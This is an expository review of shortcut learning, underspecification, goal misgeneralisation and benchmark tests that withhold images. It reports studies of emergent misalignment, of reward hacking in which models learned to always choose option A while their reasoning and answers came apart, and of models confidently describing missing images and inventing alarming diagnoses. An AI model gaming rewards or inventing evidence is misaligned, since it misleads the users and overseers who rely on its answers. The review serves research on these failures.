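In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden *confounders*, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome. In the food-stamps task, a state's economic policies might influence both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps can differ too, even if income helps determine who receives them.

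A hidden confounder can even reverse a relation. Suppose that y = x − 3u, where u is hidden. In one state, u is 0 and x is around 0, so y is around 0. In another, u is 5 and x is around 5, so y is around −10. Within each state, y rises with x, but a model that pools the two learns that y falls as x rises. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation, where methods designed to find invariant relations also learned the reversed relation. Predictions improved when they added a feature that was related to the hidden factor but did not itself affect the outcome, because this feature helped the model use the real cause correctly.

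Hidden confounding is a less certain explanation for the 16 tasks. Reddy and colleagues infer it from shifts in eight of the datasets, and asked GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders. Such shifts could also arise because the causal process itself differs, as when two states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Their estimates of the shift in the relation between features and outcome are also too high to take literally. They measure it by mutual information, which can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, but seven of the eight estimates are between 1.8 and 2.2.

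With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all the features. Nearly all the improvement came from adding plausible causes that the strict list had left out. With a simple neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%.

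Both replies leave the theory intact, since it covers only complete lists of causes. But people usually have incomplete lists, so someone choosing features for a hospital or a benefits office can't assume that the recorded causes will be more stable than the other columns in the table.

### When causal knowledge helps

Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps someone who also has a few labelled cases from the new population. That person can use the plentiful source data to train one predictor on each plausible set of features, then use the new cases to choose among them, without having to guess which features are invariant.

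Their main result says when this works. Let N be the number of candidate predictors and n the number of labelled cases from the target population. The new cases can identify the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly

log(N) / n

The formula leaves out a constant, and the theorem applies to linear predictors. It also assumes ample source data, target features that aren't too unlike the source's, and a best candidate that is already close to the best linear predictor for the target. With 16 candidates, detecting a difference of 0.5 in squared error takes about six labelled cases, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 140. Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching limit for two candidates, which is that no method can reliably choose the better one if the gap between their errors is smaller than about 1/n. Choosing the worse one then adds little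 error.

Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of feature sets to consider. Someone who knows nothing about the skin-cancer graph has to consider all 16 subsets of the four features, but knowing the graph and which variables have shifted leaves only two, the best invariant set and the full set. Since log 16 is four times log 2, the formula then requires a quarter as many labelled cases.

In the simulations, the list of candidate predictors made a difference only for medium shifts. For small shifts, the procedure picked the predictor with all four features, whatever the list. For large shifts, it found the best invariant predictor even with no causal knowledge, because the bad candidates' errors were so obvious. For medium shifts, with four labelled cases, it did worse than the best invariant predictor, and the longer the list, the worse it did. Using eight cases removed much of the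 problem.

In many real systems, nobody can supply a short list of candidate feature sets. Kostin and colleagues also tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, but no set of genes passed the test for invariance across the source data, so they used all 512 subsets. The theorem also requires a minimum number of labelled cases that grows with the number of features, which makes it hard to apply to photographs.

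### Words that inform and words that change the answer

Researchers who work on language have argued over a stricter claim, that no single word is a legitimate cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define a *competency problem* as one where each feature alone reveals nothing about the label. If there are two labels, then

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" (Gardner et al., 2021) defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature is informative about the label by itself. If the labels are equally common, every word therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The paper argues that language understanding is a competency problem, so any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic,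 and a competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone.

Real data never look like this. Gardner and colleagues model bias in data collection as people discarding some of the examples that don't fit their expectations. If they discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another review in its place, the share of "amazing" reviews that are positive becomes 1/(2 − r). Discarding half of these negative reviews raises the share from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't lower the share, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

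To detect it, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times a word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. They applied this to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time has a z of 1.4 if it appears 100 times and 14 if it appears 10,000 times. Even with a threshold of about 5, chosen to allow for testing 28,000 words, a great many words failed. Common words with a slight lean, such as "for" and "to", were among the clearest cases.

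Models had learned these associations. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as input, words with a high z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences could differ.

They also concede that using "amazing" helps classify film reviews accurately. They consider it a distraction only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, so their claim, like other definitions of a shortcut, depends on the intended task. They allow exceptions where a small combination of words nearly determines the answer. In "have ... of", for instance, the phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to "have".

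Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. His example is a toy grammar for restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Each review has a food (pizza or sushi), a verb (such as "was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. The grammar has adjustable probabilities. Suppose that reviewers praise pizza 90% of the time and sushi 10% of the time, and that 10% of all reviews, good or bad, use a negated verb. The words then compare as follows:

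| Word | Likelihood ratio for praise | Does replacing it with its opposite change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| "pizza" (or "sushi") | 9 | No |
| "delicious" (or "disappointing") | 9 | Yes |
| "was" (or "wasn't") | 1 | Yes |

"Pizza" and "delicious" are equally informative about sentiment, but only "delicious" affects it, and counting words and labels would not show this difference. "Wasn't" is uninformative by itself, although it reverses the meaning of the sentence. So whether a word is informative doesn't determine whether it is a cause. Eisenstein thinks the correlations to remove are those between sentiment and words that are informative but not causes, because they depend on who is writing. Among people who prefer sushi, "pizza" would be associated with negative sentiment.

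"Delicious" is a cause in this grammar, but it isn't a stable cue by itself either. On a site where half the reviews use a negated verb ("wasn't disappointing" for praise), the likelihood ratio of "delicious" falls to 1. As in the skin-cancer example, a predictor needs all the causes, here the verb and the adjective, to be right everywhere.

Eisenstein also notes that the direction of causation in text isn't always clear. The sentiment causes the words when a critic decides that a film is bad and then writes the review, but the words cause the label when a paid annotator reads the review and labels it. He concludes that "spurious" can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject matter.

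Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show why Gardner's standard is hard to put into practice. A training set might contain four examples: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data meet the standard. But a model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs would fix that, but longer combinations would then need balancing too, until the data contained nothing to learn.

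They also doubt that it would be desirable. In 2022, "Joe Biden" was a sensible answer to "who is the president of the US?", even though the right answer is different in a conversation about 2019 or about *The West Wing*. A model without such defaults would have no basis for answering when the context is missing, as it usually is in ordinary language.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose separating the cases by two probabilities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing it would change an example's label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it along with the rest of the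 sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this second type from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly. The model BERT, which beat chance by detecting "not", was therefore using a word that matters, but it wrongly ignored the words that "not" applied to.

### Predicting and deciding what to change

Whether a cue is a cause or an effect determines which changes would make it fail. Sun exposure, a cause of skin cancer, predicts it differently if the disease process changes or if another, unrecorded cause changes. A symptom, which is an effect, fails if the disease starts to look different. If used alone, it also misleads when the disease becomes more or less common.

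A cue doesn't have to be a cause to be useful for prediction. Knowing that a cue causes the outcome isn't enough to know whether it will predict equally well in a new place. A symptom that looks the same everywhere is a better cue than a cause whose effect varies from place to place. A model that uses only causes will often be less accurate, with no benefit.

A cue can help predict an outcome without causing it, but if somebody changes the cue, only its causal effect on the outcome counts. High blood pressure helps predict who has diabetes, but lowering it won't cure the diabetes. The same problem arises when people can manipulate a model's input. If a restaurant learned that a review site's software treats "pizza" as praise, it could add the word to its reviews without pleasing any more customers.

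Even a real cause may have a different effect elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt mention research that found smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A Californian school district could predict its test results from class size and everything else it records. But to decide whether to hire more teachers, it would need to know what smaller classes do in California.

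## When the training data fit several rules equally well

Training data can teach a model to use the right cue only if no other cue fits the data equally well, and often another does. The star and moon pictures, for example, fitted rules based on location, shape and number of white pixels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

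This differs from the case where a shortcut improves the test score. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a model trained on such photographs scores best if it uses the ink, and every well-trained model will share the fault. When the data are underspecified, a model that used the right cue would score just as well, but training may produce a model that uses another cue. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by retraining the model with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) and checking whether its behaviour in new conditions changes.

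### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Infections grow at 0.3 per day if β = 0.4 and D = 10, and also if β = 1.3 and D = 1, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But if nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the model implies that 40% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only 3% at the peak of the second.

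The same thing happens in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of its score on the pixelated one. The spread varied with the kind of damage and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. For a larger network pre-trained on another image collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast.

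For language, the researchers trained BERT five times from scratch and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Across the models, the correlation between this difference and the share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The models had the same design and training data, so this variation came from their random seeds alone.

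Researchers also call a group of near-equal models a *Rashomon set*. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separately measures how many such models there are, how much their predictions differ, and whether they rely on different input features. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets often failed to transfer from one ResNet18 to another, perhaps because the models relied on different features.

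### One picture against a thousand

Suppose a model has to learn a category from 1,000 pictures. In all of them, the objects in the category are red and round, and the other objects are blue and square. A colour rule ("red objects belong") and a shape rule ("round objects belong") both fit. Suppose also that 5% of the labels are wrong. The two rules make the same prediction for every picture, so they also get the same pictures wrong, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1 each time:

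P(colour | data) / P(shape | data) = [P(colour) / P(shape)] × 1¹⁰⁰⁰

The odds stay exactly where they were before training, and a million more pictures of the same kind wouldn't change them.

Suppose the training data also include a red square labelled as belonging. The colour rule gives that label a probability of 0.95 and the shape rule gives it 0.05, so this picture multiplies the odds in favour of colour by 19. If the odds were even before, the colour rule now has a probability of 95%. A second such picture would raise the odds to 361 to 1, as long as labelling errors are independent. Relying on one picture out of 1,001 is legitimate here because the other thousand carry no information about which of the two rules is right.

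The red square distinguishes only between those two rules, though. A third rule, "red or round objects belong", gives it the same label as the colour rule. We would need a blue circle to tell the colour rule and the third rule apart.

Ordinary training doesn't weigh evidence this way, because the red square contributes only one of the 1,001 terms in the average loss. A large network could learn the shape rule and memorise the red square as an exception.

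### What breaks the tie

If the data don't change the odds between the rules, the outcome depends on the prior. A neural network's prior is mostly a by-product of its design and training method. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue that affect whether a network uses it. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

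They built artificial data in which they could vary each property separately. Every example has a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, whose signs match the label with chosen probabilities. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where each w is a random direction and each α is an amplification. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but no more predictive. After training, the researchers tested the network on 900 combinations of the two features to see which one its decisions followed. They defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier. The subtraction matters because the best classifier may also make some use of the shortcut.

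When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a measure of class separation that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The formula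 gives only the direction of the effect, which could be tiny at that factor. Their experiment on depth used a factor of 64.

Availability also affects which features networks use in real images. In pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, Hermann and colleagues made the bird 99% predictive of the label, but ResNet18 used the background more than the best classifier would. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when they made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. Backgrounds may therefore be easy shortcuts partly because they fill so much of the picture.

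Availability is harder to measure outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut correlated more closely with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

A related explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) counts a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight-line pieces to use it. Networks trained on data with one simple feature and several equally predictive complex ones relied only on the simple one. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in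 *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such extreme results come from partly artificial datasets, where it is easier to say what counts as a feature.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* gave networks several equally useful cues and found that they favoured simple ones such as colour and, in pictures of faces, ethnicity. It also found that far more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a rule based on a favoured cue than one based on the other cues. If training acted like a prior of 1,000 to 1 for colour, and each picture in which colour and shape conflicted supported shape by 19 to 1, two such pictures wouldn't be enough to overturn the prior (19² = 361), but three would (19³ = 6,859).

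*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit simplicity bias, as a form of Occam's razor, with helping networks generalise. The bias does harm when the intended rule is the more complicated one.

For language models, it can be hard to guess which rule is the simple one. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but the general solution, misbehaving broadly, is more stable and efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that a model held to the narrow solution by an extra penalty drifted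 to the general one when training continued without it.

### Running past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent got its reward only for reaching the coin, but doing so always took it to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

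More than two rules fit the training levels. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave high values to positions by the end wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

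Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was also enough. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region in the corner, and the agent kept using location until that region was quite large. Breaking a perfect correlation therefore doesn't always stop an agent from using the cue.

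Results on colour and shape also vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another often kept some preference for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could significantly change what the agent pursued.

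In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the coin problem for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. On 135 test questions with shuffled options, this training reduced Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the share of questions on which it chose A from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen2.5 models given the same rewards remained accurate. Solving the problem and always choosing A both fitted the reward for every model, so the difference must come from the models and how they learn.

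Some models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B often reached the right answer in its written reasoning but then chose the wrong option. This happened on 66% of questions according to another language model that judged the reasoning, and on 19% according to a stricter check of the final number. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered, but others still chose A too often.

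### Whether the learner made a mistake

Every level the CoinRun agent trained on supported running to the right as strongly as reaching the coin. One can therefore blame the designers rather than the agent, because they wanted a distinction that their levels didn't contain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion through a formal test of intention, under which an agent intends to get the coin only if it would change its behaviour were the coin guaranteed anyway. The CoinRun agent would not, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places passes the test.

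The opposing view is that a learner should become less confident when rules that fit the data disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that belief should be spread over all the rules consistent with the evidence. In the example with red circles and blue squares, suppose that no conflicting picture has appeared and the two rules are equally probable. The probability that a red square carries the label "belongs" is then

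0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

A model that gives 0.95 has overstated what it knows, even if the colour rule turns out to be right.

Defenders of the learner can reply that nobody can spread belief evenly over every rule that fits, because there are infinitely many, including rules like Goodman's "grue" that change after a certain date. Any learner needs a prior, and one that strongly favours colour would justify a confidence close to 0.95.

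That reply works only if there is a reason for the prior. Simple rules often generalise well, which is some reason to favour them. But a cue isn't more likely to be the intended one just because it takes up more of the picture. A learner that has to act must choose some rule, and choosing one that fits isn't a mistake, but the learner shouldn't be highly confident in that rule if the only thing in its favour is that it was easy to learn.

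But an agent may be unable to notice that it should be less confident. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes, apparently because that state didn't represent the coin at all. Without such a representation, an agent can't detect a conflict between the coin and the end of the level.

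### Keeping several rules

One remedy is to keep several rules until something can decide between them. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis, which needs labelled training pictures and some unlabelled pictures from the new setting:

1. Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly.
2. At the same time, penalise the heads for making related predictions on the unlabelled pictures.
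3. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could use the same cue as the other and give the opposite answer. In a task with cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn the animals and the other the backgrounds. Step 3 would then pick out an example such as a cow in the desert, the equivalent of the red square.

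Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird pictures in which every training waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%, because both networks tended to learn the same easy rule. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain all or part of a network. Pictures in which the bird and background conflict are much more useful to a method that only has to choose between two rules it has already learned.

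The results were weaker on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits. In its standard version, where the misleading correlation isn't perfect, DivDis got only 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method got 81.1% when the researchers tuned its settings using labels for every group, and 40.6% when they tuned them on average accuracy. DivDis also requires unlabelled pictures in which the cues don't always appear together, because the heads can't learn to make different predictions if every available picture of a cow shows grass.

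With a language model, the simplest way to get several candidates is to sample several answers. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on code-writing models, usually sampling ten programs for each task with missing details. Taking more samples made it more likely that at least one program followed the intended interpretation. But on a large fraction of the tasks, all the programs followed the same interpretation, so the samples gave no sign that the description was incomplete. Because the samples share the same bias, their agreement is weak evidence that a task is unambiguous, though disagreement is good evidence of ambiguity.

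Another option is to exclude the unwanted rule before training starts. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes, looks for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept such as gender. If h is the activity and v is such a direction, with length 1, fine-tuning proceeds with

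h′ = h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. The model then has to fit the training data some other way. This requires no examples in which the cues conflict. In tests where the misleading cue was present in all the training data, accuracy on data with the cue reversed rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

In an earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt et al. (2025) removed the effect of gender entirely from a pronoun task. In a second task, models were given two questions at once and had to learn which to answer. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 such pairings. It failed, for example, when both questions were about grammar and the researchers couldn't find separate directions for them. A person also has to recognise the unwanted concept, and the model may then learn a different unwanted rule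 that nobody thought to remove.

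## What happens when evidence is withheld or contradicted

When several rules fit the training data, only inputs for which those rules give different answers can show which one a model has learned. Researchers can create such inputs by withholding the part that the task supposedly requires, to see whether the model still answers correctly, or by keeping a suspected cue in place and changing the correct answer. A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on the other, because only the second shows how it answers when the evidence is present.

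### Answering half a question

A *partial-input test* withholds part of the input thought to be necessary and measures the remaining accuracy. The best-known examples come from language inference, the task in SNLI, where a model judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). In 2018, two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis alone doesn't determine the answer, because "the man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. Gururangan's classifier still got about 67% of SNLI right, while guessing would get about a third.

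The people paid to write the hypotheses left traces of the label in them, and a classifier that uses these traces has learned about the writers' habits. For instance, many writers contradicted a premise by simply negating something. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a similar collection drawn from more varied texts, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times higher if it contains the word "never".

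A hypothesis-only classifier's success doesn't show that a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise, because the two are different models. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger argued this in their 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They built 600 examples with edited premises and found that RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on data where the hypothesis alone often reveals the label, could still use the premise.

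Success on partial input is less clearly a fault in multiple-choice tests. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave language models the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Memorisation alone didn't explain this, and the models could sometimes infer the question from the options.

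Suppose a test-taker can't see the question, only the options "whales are fish", "whales are mammals", "whales are reptiles" and "whales are birds". Anyone who knows about whales would pick the second, soundly inferring that the question asks for the true statement, as most questions do. If the correct option were usually the longest, a model could score just as well by measuring length, but only on tests written by the same sort of people. We can't tell from the score which method a model used. In 2025, Balepur's group studied models that reason in writing before they answer, found that many inferred the missing question, and argued that succeeding with partial input isn't always a flaw.

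Even a good reconstruction of the question is a guess, so a model has to drop the answer "mammals" if the question turns out to be "Which of these did early sailors believe?"

### Visual questions without the pictures

Asadi applied the same test to models that answer questions about images. The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Without the images, four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

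Dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them exaggerates the problem because it counts correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 63% of its accuracy by this measure. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without seeing the images. That is 44%, against 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. If guessing gets 20% right, as it would with five options, the model kept 57% of its accuracy above chance, which is lower but still a lot.

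The model mentioned at the start, which ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark, can't process images. Asadi took a small Qwen2.5 language model, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had the X-rays, but only the model had studied the benchmark's questions, more than half a million of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about skill in radiology, but it shows a problem with ReXVQA, whose questions evidently allow a good score without the skill they are supposed to measure.

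Training also gives a model little reason to use the image when the text is this informative. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how little. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. Under the standard training loss, the difference between them is

L(text only) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

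H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the mutual information between the answer and the image given the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no answer. If the text makes both answers equally likely, a model that ignores the image misses 1 bit of information per question. If the text alone makes one answer 95% likely, the model misses only 0.29 bits. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change either amount, so whether the model learns to use the image may depend on whether that rule is easier to learn than one that uses only the text.

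### Knowledge, leaks and guesses

Ahmed and colleagues also put 4,751 questions from ten sources to five models, with and without the images. At least one model was right without the image on 2,190 of them, or 46%. The count sounds damning, but five models have five chances to guess. If each guesses independently among k options, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/k)⁵

which is 76% for four options and 97% for two. Ahmed and colleagues compared the counts with what guessing would produce:

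| Type of question | At least one model right without the image | Expected from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (2,280) | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no (536) | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Open-ended (1,935) | 17.5% | no chance level |

The first two rows are below the guessing rate because models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing, so they provide almost no evidence. The 17.5% is better evidence because it comes from open-ended questions, which models can't answer by picking a letter.

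The benefit of seeing the image varied by source. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the models averaged 12% correct without the image and 89% with it. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, they averaged 41% without the image and 43% with it. Either the text of those medical questions contains nearly everything the models could use, or the models can't read the images well enough to benefit from them, and withholding the image can't show which.

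It also doesn't separate knowledge from leakage. If a finding is rare on chest X-rays, "no" is usually the right answer to a question about it, and a model that answers "no" for that reason is using a fact about patients. That fact would help on any test built from similar patients, though it wouldn't justify a diagnosis for one of them. A pattern in how a benchmark's writers construct wrong options helps only on that benchmark. Asadi reports that mentioning the benchmark's name in the prompt significantly raised accuracy, which points to leakage or memorised test items. The name contains no medical information, so it could help only a model that had learned something about the benchmark.

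Asadi's remedy, called B-Clean, discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA and about a quarter of the questions in two other benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that B-Clean does more than remove leaks. It also discards questions on which a reasonable expectation happens to be right and keeps those on which it is wrong. Random guessing by three models would also eliminate 49% of the questions. Asadi therefore recommends using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

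Careful question design reduces how often models answer correctly without seeing the evidence, but doesn't eliminate it. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions about spectra, gels, microscope images and other laboratory data. The designers removed or revised any question that a reader could answer from the text alone. Even so, 28 recent models averaged 21.0% accuracy without the images, compared with 35.5% with them.

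Han and colleagues also counted how often a model pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer. Without the images, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.7% to 19.9%, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 54.9% to 31.4%. But Astra declined to answer 48.0% of the questions and Argon 0.8%, and the scoring counts a refusal as an error. Astra's larger drop therefore doesn't show that it depends more on images, because part of the drop comes from refusals, which most users would want when an image is missing.

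### Describing an image that isn't there

Asadi wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as one about the type of fracture visible in an X-ray, and sent them to leading models without any images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluations commonly include, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi calls this the *mirage effect*. The answer may be correct and may rest on sound knowledge of what such images usually show, but the description of the evidence is false. A model that answers from background knowledge could instead state that it has no image.

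The findings invented for missing images tend to be alarming. Asadi asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying the images. The model diagnosed disease much more often than it reported normal results, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among its most frequent diagnoses. If an upload fails unnoticed, a patient could get a diagnosis from a model that never received the image.

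GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. Asadi infers that the model answers in two different modes, and that hidden patterns in the questions help it only when it proceeds as if the image were there. The request to guess may instead make the model more cautious or lead it to reason less, and we can't determine from accuracy alone which explanation is right. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the image. Whichever explanation is right, this check will miss some of those questions.

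Letting models answer "unknown" doesn't reliably help either. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) added that option for seven open models. With no image, six of them never chose it and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of the six chose it for about 80% of images heavily obscured by noise, so they could use the option, but apparently not when there was no image.

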